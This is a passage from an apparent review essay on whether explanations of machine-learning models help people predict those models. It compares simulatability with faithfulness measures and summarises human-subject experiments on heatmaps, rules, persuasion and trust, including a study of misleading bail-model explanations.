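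A high score is also hard to interpret if simulatability is only a necessary condition for faithfulness. Mills and colleagues try to make high scores more informative by how they design their benchmark. Its questions are scenarios with blanks, and some of the phrases that fill the blanks appear only in the test questions, so a simulator can't just interpolate between examples it has seen. The benchmark also avoids questions with objectively correct answers. If a model is usually right about calculus, for example, a short calculus lesson would help people predict its answers without containing any information about the model.

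These precautions are sensible, but new inputs don't necessarily separate a true explanation from a false one. The bank could test its explanation with incomes and postcodes that the reader has never seen. If richer people still live in the approved postcodes, she will again get about 90% right by relying on income.

Mayne and colleagues use prediction to measure faithfulness. They hold that reading a faithful explanation should make people better at predicting what the model does with similar inputs. Among their reasons are that earlier accounts of faithfulness don't specify how to measure it and that many existing tests can only detect failures. For example, a researcher might add a misleading hint to a question and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. As models get better at ignoring such hints, this test has less to detect, but researchers can still test whether explanations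 help with prediction.

Mayne and colleagues accept that the measure's validity depends on which changed inputs researchers choose. Changing one feature at a time can miss interactions between features. Invented changes can produce patients whose medical details are inconsistent. If an input changes too much, the reader may need to know the model's other beliefs. In an example they take from *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. A reader can't tell from this whether the model would answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because she doesn't know what weight the model would give the bill.

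To avoid these problems, Mayne and colleagues use real records that differ from the original in at most two features. This makes the test realistic, but it also preserves the correlations that can hide a false explanation. In the loan example, if two applicants differ in income but their postcodes lead to the same decision, one of them must be among the 10 in every 100 whose income and postcode conflict. These are the pairs that expose the bank's explanation, and real data contain few of them. If the test included only applicants whose income and postcode agree, the explanation would have a normalised gain of 1, which Mayne and colleagues describe as "perfectly faithful". It seems better to test with real records to find out how well an explanation works in normal use, and also with deliberate conflicts to find out whether it's true.

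Mayne and colleagues also accept that better predictions don't by themselves prove that an explanation gives the model's true criteria, since any plausible text might help the simulator. They therefore compared models' self-explanations with explanations that other models wrote for the same answers, and the self-explanations improved predictions slightly more. This is evidence that self-explanations contain some information about the model that outsiders lack. But a self-explanation could contain such information and still cite income when the model had used postcode.

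A third view is that simulatability is a kind of faithfulness. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, describe it as faithfulness with the predictor restricted to people or language-model judges. They credit the idea to *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, which allowed only people as predictors. According to that paper, researchers usually measured faithfulness by training a program to predict a model's outputs from its explanations, and replacing the program with a person turns this into a test of simulatability. This view also accounts for a model's weights, which a program can use to predict outputs but a person can't.

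On this view, though, the bank's explanation is about 90% faithful, because a program could predict from income as well as a person could. The view holds only if "faithful" means some program can use the explanation to predict the model. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* itself defines faithfulness as consistency with the model's decision process, and by that definition the bank's explanation is unfaithful. Allowing language models as judges also weakens the restriction, since they are black boxes too.

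Hong and Roth don't hold this view consistently. They ask whether self-explanations that are not strictly faithful can still help people predict a model, which treats prediction and faithfulness as separate. They also say they use simulatability to measure how useful explanations are, and warn that the result may largely depend on how researchers change the questions.

For Poché and colleagues, the main difference is usefulness. They think measures of faithfulness assess only how well an explanation reflects the model's decision process, while simulatability measures whether a reader can use the explanation. This view fits the examples best, because most applicants can use the bank's explanation even though it is false, while the list of weights is accurate but no help to a person.

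But an explanation can stop being useful if the inputs change. If the bank opens branches in a city where rich and poor people share postcodes, readers who predict decisions from income will make many more mistakes. How useful an explanation is also depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who wants to guess next week's decisions may not care that the income explanation is false, but a regulator who wants to know whether the bank discriminates against certain neighbourhoods needs the true one. She too wants to predict a decision, the one the model would have made if the same person had lived somewhere else.

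### When faithfulness measures disagree

Researchers don't agree on how to measure faithfulness, which makes it harder to say how far simulatability falls short of it. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves soon called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. They argued that an explanation should identify what caused the model's decision, and that those causes should also fit the behaviour people expect when they read it. An explanation can list the right causes and still give people the wrong idea of what the model did.

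Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show how much the choice of measure matters. They consider feature attributions and rationales, where a rationale is a set of features that someone has picked out as important without scoring them. Let s(x) be the model's score for the decision on input x, such as the probability of rejection. Three of the measures they discuss are:

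- **Infidelity** treats the attribution scores as predictions. Researchers change the input, use the scores to predict how far s will fall, and take the average of (predicted fall − actual fall)². Lower is better.
- **Sufficiency** is s(x) − s(x with only the chosen features kept). Lower is better, because it means that those features are nearly enough to produce the decision.
- **Comprehensiveness** is s(x) − s(x with the chosen features removed). Higher is better, because it means that the decision depended on them.

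Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a model with four features, A, B, C and D. The model's score is 20 when all four are present (dividing the scores by 20 would turn them into probabilities). Removing a single feature lowers the score by 12 for A, 3 for B, 2 for C and 1 for D. The table compares three attributions. Infidelity tests the removal of one feature at a time, while sufficiency and comprehensiveness use each attribution's two highest-scoring features.

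| Attribution to A, B, C, D | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A and B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B and C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C and D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first attribution has the best infidelity, because it predicts the effect of each single removal exactly. The third has the best comprehensiveness, because removing C and D together lowers the model's score to 1. Removing only C leaves the score at 18, and removing only D leaves it at 19, because each can substitute for the other. The second attribution has the best sufficiency, because B and C alone give a score of 7, while A and B alone give only 1.

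These calculations contain no measurement error, so more careful measurement couldn't make them agree. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is incompletely specified. An explanation should be accurate about the model, but a list of features doesn't make a claim definite enough to be accurate or inaccurate. Someone who names B and C might mean that the decision depended on them, or that they would have been enough without A and D. Before measuring faithfulness, researchers have to decide which inputs to compare, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published measures in terms of these three choices.

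They also argue that researchers aren't working with rival concepts of faithfulness, because all eight measures judge explanations by the model's outputs. This argument is less convincing, since their framework only includes measures that do so. They mention another possible account, in which an explanation is faithful only if it is part of the model's internal calculation. Comparing outputs can't show whether an explanation is faithful in that sense. Their conclusion may also matter less for explanations in words, because a statement like "The model rejects anyone with more than two late payments" makes a much more definite claim than a list of features.

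Their case study is about real loan decisions. A US creditor that rejects an applicant must state its principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rules requires those reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The bank with the postcode model would break this rule if it cited income, no matter how well its customers could predict its decisions.

The rule doesn't specify which true factors count as the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure from Wells Fargo researchers that compares a rejected applicant with an approved profile and divides the difference in risk score among the factors. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score together but nothing separately. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure assigns 2 points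 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice limited to two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If her credit use was recorded wrongly, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

One could instead name the factors that would lower the score most if the applicant corrected them one at a time. Shanklin and colleagues point out that this fails when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty and the applicant has both. Correcting one wouldn't remove the penalty, so the method would attribute none of it to either problem. They think the choice should depend on what the notice is for, and they leave this case unresolved because there are reasons on both sides.

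Researchers face the same choice when they write questions for a simulation test. If they ask which single correction would lower the applicant's score most, a reader of the Wells Fargo notice will probably say missed payments, which is wrong. If they ask whether correcting both named factors or both halves of the pair would lower the score more, she will probably choose the named factors. She will be right, because correcting the named factors lowers the score by 5.5 points and correcting the pair lowers it by 4.

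People who object that simulatability falls short of "real" faithfulness need to define faithfulness. Some measures of faithfulness, such as comprehensiveness, also work by changing inputs and observing the model's outputs, but they use a formula instead of a reader. A simulation test on the same changed inputs would provide similar evidence, though its result would also depend on how well the reader used the explanation.

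Some explanations are more faithful than others, even though the measures can disagree. Suppose the postcode model rejects an applicant with a low income, and let the score be 1 for a rejected postcode and 0 for an approved one. Replacing her low income with a high one leaves the score at 1, so the bank's explanation has a comprehensiveness of 0. Keeping her income and replacing her postcode with an approved one lowers the score to 0, so its sufficiency is 1. If the explanation gives income an importance score of 1 and postcode an importance score of 0, and the researcher changes each in turn, its infidelity is also 1. The true explanation does better on all three measures, with a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency and infidelity of 0.

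The measures agree here because only one feature matters, so there are no interactions between features to interpret in different ways. The false explanation would still score 90% on an ordinary simulation test. The objection holds for that test, but the problem is the choice of applicants, since the same explanation scores 0% on the edited applicants.

"Real" faithfulness could also mean a match with the calculation inside the model. Simulation tests don't establish such a match, and neither do infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. This limitation may not matter much to a regulator. If an explanation predicted the model's decision on every possible application, including ones where only the postcode changed, she could use it to find out which applicants the model treats differently. An engineer who plans to retrain the model has more reason to care, because two models that make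 identical decisions today could respond differently to the same new training data.

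## Experiments that ask people to predict a model

The readers in the loan examples apply every explanation without a mistake. Real people forget explanations, misread them and get tired, so measuring how much an explanation helps them requires an experiment. Between 2018 and 2021, several research groups ran such experiments on the explanation methods of the time, which mostly scored or highlighted parts of the input to a fairly small model. Many of these methods produced no detectable simulatability gain, though a few produced large ones. Experiments with people have continued in 2026. In one, Hong and Roth had people predict GPT-4's answers from its self-explanations, but new studies of highlights and rules are most relevant to why the older methods so often failed.

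### What a fair test needs

Most mistakes in designing these experiments make explanations look better than they are. Hase and Bansal's forward test avoided label leakage by testing people on new inputs without explanations. The model was wrong on half of those inputs, so people couldn't succeed just by knowing the true answers. The test items were split evenly between the model's two outputs, so always predicting the same one would score only 50%. In their counterfactual test, the changed input had a 50% chance of getting the same output as the original, so always predicting "no change" was no better than guessing.

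The baseline, how well people predict the model without explanations, is harder to get right. In the forward test, participants first studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and the true answers, then predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. Next they studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations because the second round added nothing else. But participants also saw the examples a second time, which could also have improved their predictions.

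Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, object that this fixed order lets people improve through practice. They put each of their own participants in only one condition, which removes the problem but requires more people, because one group may happen to contain better guessers than another. Hase and Bansal could also have kept their design and added a group that studied the examples twice without seeing an explanation. Practice can't account for their null results, though, because it would have made the explanations look more helpful.

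Colin and colleagues also included a control that earlier studies lacked. One group got heatmaps that highlighted whatever was eye-catching in an image and had nothing to do with the model. If heatmaps help only by making people look more carefully, this group should improve too.

When the test leaves out the explanations, participants have to remember them. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants, who weren't allowed to look back at the examples, said this was difficult. Colin and colleagues let people consult the training examples during the test. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) gave participants one test item after every two training items, so nobody had to remember an explanation for long.

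### Five methods on text and tables

Hase and Bansal explained two small neural networks. One classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Both were right a little over 80% of the time.

The study compared five explanation methods. LIME listed up to five words or features with a weight for each. Anchor gave a condition, such as the presence of a particular word, under which the model would very probably give the same output. Decision Boundary changed the input one step at a time until the output flipped, and showed the steps. Prototype, which is a model as well as an explanation method, classified each input by its similarity to stored cases and showed the closest one. Composite combined the other four.

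The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Hase and Bansal excluded three of them and tested ten people twice, which gave 39 tests, or about four for each combination of method and dataset. The tests produced 1,103 forward predictions and 1,063 counterfactual ones. Before seeing any explanations, participants got about 63% right on text and 71% on tabular data.

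The table gives the change in accuracy after participants saw explanations, in percentage points, with the 95% margin of error. The text and tabular columns combine both tests, and the forward and counterfactual columns combine both datasets.

| Method | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.99 ± 9.58 | 11.25 ± 8.83 | 5.70 ± 9.05 | 5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchor | 1.71 ± 9.43 | 5.01 ± 8.58 | 0.86 ± 10.48 | 5.66 ± 7.91 |
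| Prototype | 3.68 ± 9.67 | 1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | 9.53 ± 8.55 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | 5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | 2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | 3.80 ± 11.09 | 0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | 7.36 ± 9.38 |

Only two of the 20 intervals exclude zero, those for LIME on tabular data and for Prototype on the counterfactual test. If no method had any effect, about one interval in 20 would exclude zero by chance. The p-values for these two gains are 0.014 and 0.032. Neither would remain significant after a standard correction for even 10 comparisons, which requires a p-value below 0.005, so both gains are tentative.

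The other 18 results are not good evidence that the methods fail, either. Every interval in the table extends to a gain of at least 6 points, and all but two extend to more than 10. Hase and Bansal say that some of the methods may help by an amount they couldn't measure precisely.

Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME and Composite got some of the highest ratings on both datasets. But Composite raised accuracy on tabular data by only 0.33 points, while LIME alone raised it by 11.25. The intervals are too wide to be sure that Composite did worse, but if it did, four explanations at once may be too much to take in.

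Hase and Bansal then checked whether people predicted better on the counterfactual items whose explanations they had rated more highly, and found no clear relationship. Raising a rating from 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points on text, and between −2.6 and +5.3 on tabular data. A useful relationship is still possible, since 5 points per step would add up to a large difference over a seven-point scale, but these results give researchers no reason to substitute ratings for a prediction test.

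### Practice compared with explanation

People can get much better at predicting a model without seeing any explanations. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, recruited 280 online workers to predict a model that answers questions about images. Some workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others picked its exact answer from a list of 1,000. Each worker saw one question, such as what colour the umbrella is, with 50 training images and 50 test images.

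Some workers got feedback on each training image. This raised their accuracy at predicting failures on the test images from 62.7% to about 75.8%, and at predicting exact answers from 21.3% to 51.1%. Part of the second improvement came from learning which answers were common, since always giving the model's most frequent answer to the question would have scored 31.4%. Workers also noticed some of the model's tendencies, such as being bad at counting and often naming the most prominent colour in the picture when asked about a small object.

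Chandrasekaran and colleagues showed workers either a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers (with the answers hidden), a map of the image regions and words the model gave most weight to, or a heatmap from Grad-CAM, an attribution method for image models. They tried giving explanations with feedback, without feedback, and with feedback only during training. Explanations made no statistically significant difference to how well workers predicted the model. When the researchers did the task themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there. They also had a group that got feedback but no explanations, which is close to the baseline that Hase and Bansal say no study before their own had included.

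Arora and colleagues gave their 173 participants a much better chance to learn. The models in their study classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People get about 60% right on this task and the models almost 90%, so prior knowledge helps little in predicting the outputs. After guessing the output for a review, participants edited the text to lower the model's confidence, and saw its output change as they typed. During training, they could also watch the explanation change. The session lasted 90 minutes, and participants saw the model's output on about 225 different texts.

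Explanations didn't detectably improve people's predictions, even for a linear model that adds up a weight for each word. Participants who saw the weights correctly predicted 54.5% of its outputs, compared with 53.1% for those who didn't. The estimated effect was 2.3 percentage points, with an interval from −2.1 to 6.7. For the other model, a neural language model called BERT, four types of explanation changed accuracy by between −1.7 and +3.4 points, and all four intervals included zero. These figures include every guess from the first training review onwards, some made before participants had seen many explanations, so they may understate what people had learned by the end.

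Some explanations did help with editing. Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate BERT and showed one group the 20 words the linear model associated most strongly with each type of review, along with highlights based on its weights. In the test, where these participants no longer saw explanations, their edits lowered BERT's confidence by an average of 23.6 points, compared with 9.2 for people who had never had explanations. Their edits also flipped BERT's output on 31.6% of reviews, compared with 12.4%. LIME and Integrated Gradients, another attribution method, didn't produce a detectable improvement in the test.

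So the participants with the word lists had learned something about BERT that didn't show in their predictions. A person can lower the model's confidence by knowing just a few words that push it in the right direction, but has to weigh all the words in a review to predict the output. Researchers who measure only prediction accuracy can miss this sort of partial knowledge.

### Models that people can run by hand

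Adding up many small effects is hard even when people can see all the numbers. Arora and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people could simulate a linear model of property prices with two features but not a model with eight.

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* gave participants the complete model and a worksheet for the arithmetic. The researchers recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had really tried. The data were artificial, so nobody could use outside knowledge. The neural networks had only one hidden layer of three units.

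After people had run a model by hand, the researchers changed one number in the input and asked for the new output. This time the worksheet showed participants' earlier calculations but had no blanks for new ones. Accuracy was 77% for decision trees, the same as before the change, 62% for logistic regressions (down from 64%) and 54% for neural networks (down from 60%). The neural network result was not distinguishable from random guessing, which would score 50%. Many people could therefore work through a small network's arithmetic without being able to predict the effect of a small change. For the neural network, 36% of participants got both questions right, compared with 46% for logistic regression and 64% for the decision tree.

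The researchers also counted the operations that each prediction required. In one of their trees, an input that reached its answer after 5 levels took 17 operations, and one that took 10 levels required 32. People took longer when there were more operations, sometimes over 30 minutes for a neural network. Decision trees were the only models for which accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose. Lipton asked whether "big" should refer to the size of a model or to the length of one calculation, and these results suggest that length matters even within one kind of model.

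Participants consistently failed on the largest neural networks, which took more than 100 operations. But no participant received a decision tree or logistic regression that took that many operations, so the failure could be due to the length of the calculation or to something about neural networks.

### Where heatmaps help

Colin and colleagues found the largest gains of any of these studies, but only on some tasks. They recruited 1,150 people and tested six attribution methods that produce heatmaps of the important parts of an image. Each participant completed three rounds, each with five training images and seven test images without heatmaps.

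In one task, the model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In another, it classified leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. In the third, it often confused two species of fox, and participants had to work out when it would go wrong.

The table gives each method's "utility", which is accuracy with heatmaps divided by accuracy without them, combined over the three rounds. A score of 1 means the heatmaps did not help, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement.

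| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

In the last husky round, people who trained with Grad-CAM correctly predicted 84.1% of outputs, compared with 62.9% for people who trained without heatmaps. That is a gain of 21 percentage points, or a normalised gain of 0.57. The unrelated heatmaps had almost no effect, so closer attention is unlikely to account for the result. No method improved predictions for the foxes.

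Colin and colleagues then checked whether Deletion, a standard measure of faithfulness, could have predicted these results. Deletion removes the pixels that a heatmap marks as most important and measures how far the model's score falls. Some of the least useful methods had among the best Deletion scores, and the overall relationship between Deletion scores and usefulness was weak and possibly negative.

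They think heatmaps failed on the foxes because a heatmap shows people where to look but not what to look for. Someone who learns that the ears matter still doesn't know whether the model responds to pointed ears or wide ones. They support this explanation with the finding that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions looked similar in both classes. The explanation is plausible, but they tested only three tasks, which differed in many other ways.

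An explanation's accuracy may still matter. Real attribution methods also differ in how cluttered and readable their heatmaps are, which could hide the effect of accuracy. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the look of their heatmaps constant and varied only how well they matched the truth. They showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated model classified as A or B. One bump in each line decided the class, a peak for A or a valley for B, but the line had other peaks and valleys of similar size. The heatmap marked which bump counted without revealing the class, so participants could see it during the test without label leakage.

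Participants correctly predicted 69.0% of outputs when the heatmap covered exactly the right part of the line, 62.5% when 85% of the highlighted area was right, 54.4% at 70%, and 52.5% at 55%. Guessing would score 50%. Participants' accuracy was clearly lower with the 70% heatmaps than with the 100% heatmaps, with an interval of 7 to 22 points for the difference. Baer and colleagues couldn't tell whether going from 100% to 85% made a difference.

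A badly misplaced heatmap is therefore almost useless, but a small improvement in faithfulness might not help anyone. Baer and colleagues also found that people's ratings of the explanations correlated with how accurately they predicted the model only when the heatmaps were completely correct. With a real model, people don't know whether the heatmaps are completely correct.

### Too little information, or too hard to use

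When an explanation doesn't improve people's predictions, it may contain little information about how the model behaves on new inputs, or people may be unable to extract that information in a short session. Researchers need better explanation methods to fix the first problem, but better training or presentation might be enough to fix the second.

Some explanations contained too little information. In one of Hase and Bansal's counterfactual items, the model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Replacing "bittersweet" and two other words made the output negative. Anchor's whole explanation was the word "bittersweet", and its rule applied only when that word was present, so it didn't cover the altered review. LIME gave all five of its words tiny weights, which suggested that changing them would make no difference. More time with these explanations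 wouldn't have helped people predict the output, and only 7 of 13 predictions were correct.

The editing results support the same conclusion. Arora and colleagues' participants learned enough from the lists of words in 90 minutes to manipulate BERT more effectively afterwards. LIME and Integrated Gradients, which explain one input at a time, didn't help participants in sessions of the same length.

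Chandrasekaran and colleagues have evidence for both readings. They trained programs to predict when the image model would fail. Always predicting success scored 58.3%, and a program given the model's confidence in its top five answers scored only 61.4%, so the bar chart contained little useful information. But a program given the question and the Grad-CAM heatmap scored 73.1%, compared with 65% for one given the question and general features of the image, so the heatmaps apparently did contain information about failures. The programs learned from far more than 50 examples, however, and workers with feedback alone already scored about 75.8%, so the heatmaps may have added little to what those workers knew.

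The best evidence that people struggle to use good explanations comes from Baer and colleagues' study, where heatmaps marked exactly the part of the line that determined the output. The rule fits in one sentence. Some participants learned it and predicted very well, but others stayed near chance after 20 training examples with feedback. Some lines may have been ambiguous even to a person who knew the rule, but that can't explain why people with the same kind of heatmap performed so differently. A few people predicted accurately but described the wrong rule, so good predictions don't guarantee that someone can say how a model works.

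Memory and choice of strategy probably limit how well people can predict a model. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026, *Rules or Weights?*) had 340 people use a decision tree, a list of weights or both to predict models of wine quality and mushroom type. The weights helped most with wine, and the tree's rules helped most with mushrooms. People predicted significantly less accurately when they had to recall the rules instead of reading them, but not when they had to recall the weights. They did even worse when they had to change one attribute to flip the model's output, the task Doshi-Velez and Kim originally called counterfactual simulation.

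Bin Rawshan and colleagues also built a computer simulation of how participants reasoned and fitted it to their answers. For the wine weights, simulated reasoners who did approximate mental arithmetic got 48.1% of predictions right, while those who gradually learned how much each attribute mattered got 73.3%. For the mushrooms, where the numbers were smaller, arithmetic did better, at 62.7% to 52.8%. If the simulation is right, two people with the same explanation could differ in accuracy by 25 percentage points because of how they used it. But nobody has confirmed these figures by teaching real people one strategy or the other.

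A short session can be enough for people to learn from an explanation. Colin and colleagues' participants took only five to eight minutes and saw 15 training images, yet Grad-CAM greatly improved their predictions of how a model would classify huskies and wolves. The rule that the model relies on snow is easy to notice, remember and apply. The results so far suggest that people learn quickly from explanations that reveal something this simple, and much less from scores they have to combine or from facts about a single input. Many models may not have such a simple rule.

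Researchers could better separate the two readings by adding a group that gets correct explanations, in the same format, of a model that follows a one-sentence rule. If those participants also stay near chance, a null result for a more complicated model is weak evidence about whether its explanations contain useful information. If they do well, the format and session length are probably adequate, and the explanations of the complicated model are more likely to be the problem.

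## Experiments on persuasion, trust and decisions

Most people who use a model don't have to predict it. A loan officer, for example, can follow or ignore the model's advice when she decides whether to lend. Experiments on decisions like hers measure how often people agree with the model, how much they say they trust it, or how accurate their final decisions are. Each of these differs from how well people can predict the model, and an explanation can change one without changing the others.

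In the following invented example, a model advises an officer on 100 applicants, and its advice is right for 80 of them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the model when it is right | 48 of 80 (60%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Follows the model when it is wrong | 12 of 20 (60%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Her own rating of her trust in the model, from 1 to 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Makes the right decision | 56 of 100 | 68 of 100 |
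| Predicts the model's output in a separate test | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

The explanations make the officer more willing to follow the model, whether or not it is right. Her decisions improve by 12 percentage points because the model is usually right. But she is no better at telling good advice from bad, and she has learned nothing that helps her predict the model.

Let p be the share of cases in which the model is right, a the share of its right answers that people follow, and b the share of its wrong answers that they follow. If there are only two options, rejecting wrong advice gives the right decision, so:

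accuracy of the joint decision = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

If an explanation raises a and b by the same amount d, this accuracy changes by (2p − 1) × d. For the officer, the change is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, or 12 points. If the model were right only half the time, the same explanations would not change her accuracy, and if it were right 40% of the time, they would lower it by 4 points. So a study can find that explanations improve decisions even when they only make people more compliant.

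### Why ratings can reward persuasion

Herman contrasts persuasive explanations, which in the broad sense give up some accuracy to suit the reader, with descriptive ones, which match the model as closely as their format allows. If the format is a short list of rules, for example, the descriptive explanation is the list that agrees with the model most often.

Herman worries that testing explanations on people will favour persuasive ones. People understand and trust a model more easily when it fits what they already believe. Suppose loan officers believe that income decides most applications, but the model mainly uses late payments. The officers may rate an explanation that emphasises income above a more accurate one. Researchers then publish the methods with the best ratings and others copy them, so the field can drift unintentionally towards explanations that people like. Herman thinks machine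 translation researchers can better tolerate this kind of bias in human judges because they want to match human performance.

This position paper reported no experiment, but later results are consistent with its concern. In *HIVE* (2021), which tested explanations of image models on people, participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In Hase and Bansal's study, participants' ratings of explanations didn't clearly track how well the participants predicted the model.

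One of two remedies Herman suggests is to produce explanations in two steps, first fitting the closest match to the model and then simplifying it for the reader. Researchers can then measure how much the simplification reduces accuracy.

The other is to include the reader's expectations in the formula that the explanation method optimises. Let m be the model's estimate that an applicant will default, u the officer's own estimate and e the explanation's. A purely descriptive method could minimise (m − e)². Herman's proposal adds a term, C × (u − e)², where C runs from 0 to 1 and represents how far the officer trusts her own judgement over the explanation. For a single applicant, the best value is then:

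e = (m + C × u) ÷ (1 + C)

If the model estimates a 20% risk and the officer expects 80%, the explanation gives 20% when C is 0 and 50% when C is 1. An explanation that gives 50% describes the model poorly, but researchers can see how much accuracy they have given up and choose a lower C. However, as Herman admits, they need to know what each reader believes, which is hard to find out. *Explaining Explanations* (2018), a survey that repeats Herman's warning, makes the simpler recommendation that systems also offer more detailed and complete descriptions, even if these are harder to read.

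Herman counts simplification as persuasion. In that sense, forward simulation rewards persuasion too, because people predict badly from explanations they can't follow. But a prediction test can expose a simplification that leaves out too much. An officer who only rates the income explanation can give it 7 out of 7 and never find out that it was wrong.

### Accepting right and wrong advice

By 2020, several studies had reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Gagan Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that, in these studies, the model alone was more accurate than people using its help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the model's help, but the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. When a model is that much more accurate than its users, anything that makes them agree with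 it more often will look helpful.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose three tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. In the first two, people judged whether reviews were positive or negative, with beer reviews in one task and book reviews in the other. The model was right on 84% of the 50 reviews in each set, and people working alone in a pilot study scored 87% on beers and 85% on books. The third task used 20 logic questions from a law school admission test, on which the model scored 65% and people 67%. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online, and about 100 completed each version of each task. For the reviews, they paid a bonus for scoring above 90%, which nobody could earn by always following the model.

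One group saw the model's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw explanations, which for the reviews were highlighted words that LIME had scored as important. Some people saw highlights only for the answer the model chose, and others saw highlights for both answers. In an "adaptive" version, people saw highlights for the other answer only when the model's confidence was low.

On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the model's answer and confidence, which was also better than the model alone. When they also saw highlights for the model's answer, they scored 88%. No type of explanation significantly improved on showing only the answer and confidence in any of the three tasks.

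The averages combine opposite effects. Explaining only the chosen answer tended to raise people's accuracy when the model was right. When it was wrong, the same explanations lowered accuracy on beer reviews and logic questions but raised it by 5% on book reviews. The often-quoted conclusion that explanations increase acceptance of the model's answer "regardless of its correctness" therefore doesn't hold for every task. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model's mistakes on book reviews were easy to spot, so people learned to rely on it less. Everyone saw the same few wrong answers, eight in each set of reviews and seven among the logic questions, so a different set of mistakes might have produced a different pattern.

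One of the researchers, not the model, wrote the explanations for the logic questions. The researcher wrote a short argument for every option, including the wrong ones, and people saw the argument for whichever option the model had chosen. These arguments contained no information about how the model worked, but they made people do better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. So if people accept a model's answer more often after reading an explanation, this isn't evidence that they have learned anything about the model.

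People's opinions of the help they got were no better a guide. On beer reviews, 70% found the model's assistance useful when it came with adaptive explanations chosen by a researcher, compared with 57% when it came with only the model's confidence, but the explanations didn't make them more accurate. The study didn't ask anyone to predict the model, so the explanations might have improved predictions without improving decisions.

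### A predictive explanation that hides the reason

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tried to build misleading explanations. They used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States, and a model that labelled each defendant as risky or not. First they asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant such a model should use. The students were most opposed to using race and gender, and most in favour of using previous jail terms and previous failures to appear in court.

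The researchers then built a model that did the reverse, using race and gender but not jail terms or missed court dates. Its predictions were right about 83% of the time. They also wrote three sets of rules that imitated its outputs, and checked by computer how often each set's predictions matched the model's on new defendants. 41 of the students then each saw either the model's own rules or one of the imitations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

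| What the student saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Agreement with the model | Students who would trust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Imitation with all four facts | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Imitation with none of them | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Imitation with only the approved facts | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

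All three imitations matched the model closely, so differences in accuracy can't explain the differences in trust. Students mostly wanted to know whether race and gender appeared in the rules. With only about ten students in each group, the gap between 70% and 88% could easily be due to chance, but the gap between 9% and 88% is too large for that.

The imitation with only the approved facts is predictive and persuasive but unfaithful. Anyone who applied its rules correctly would predict about 98% of the model's outputs, and most students who read it trusted the model, but it left out race and gender, which the model used. Lakkaraju and Bastani didn't ask the students to make predictions or report how well someone could predict without the rules, so the 98% isn't a measured simulatability gain. Still, a high score on ordinary cases would not have protected these students from trusting a model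 that used race and gender.

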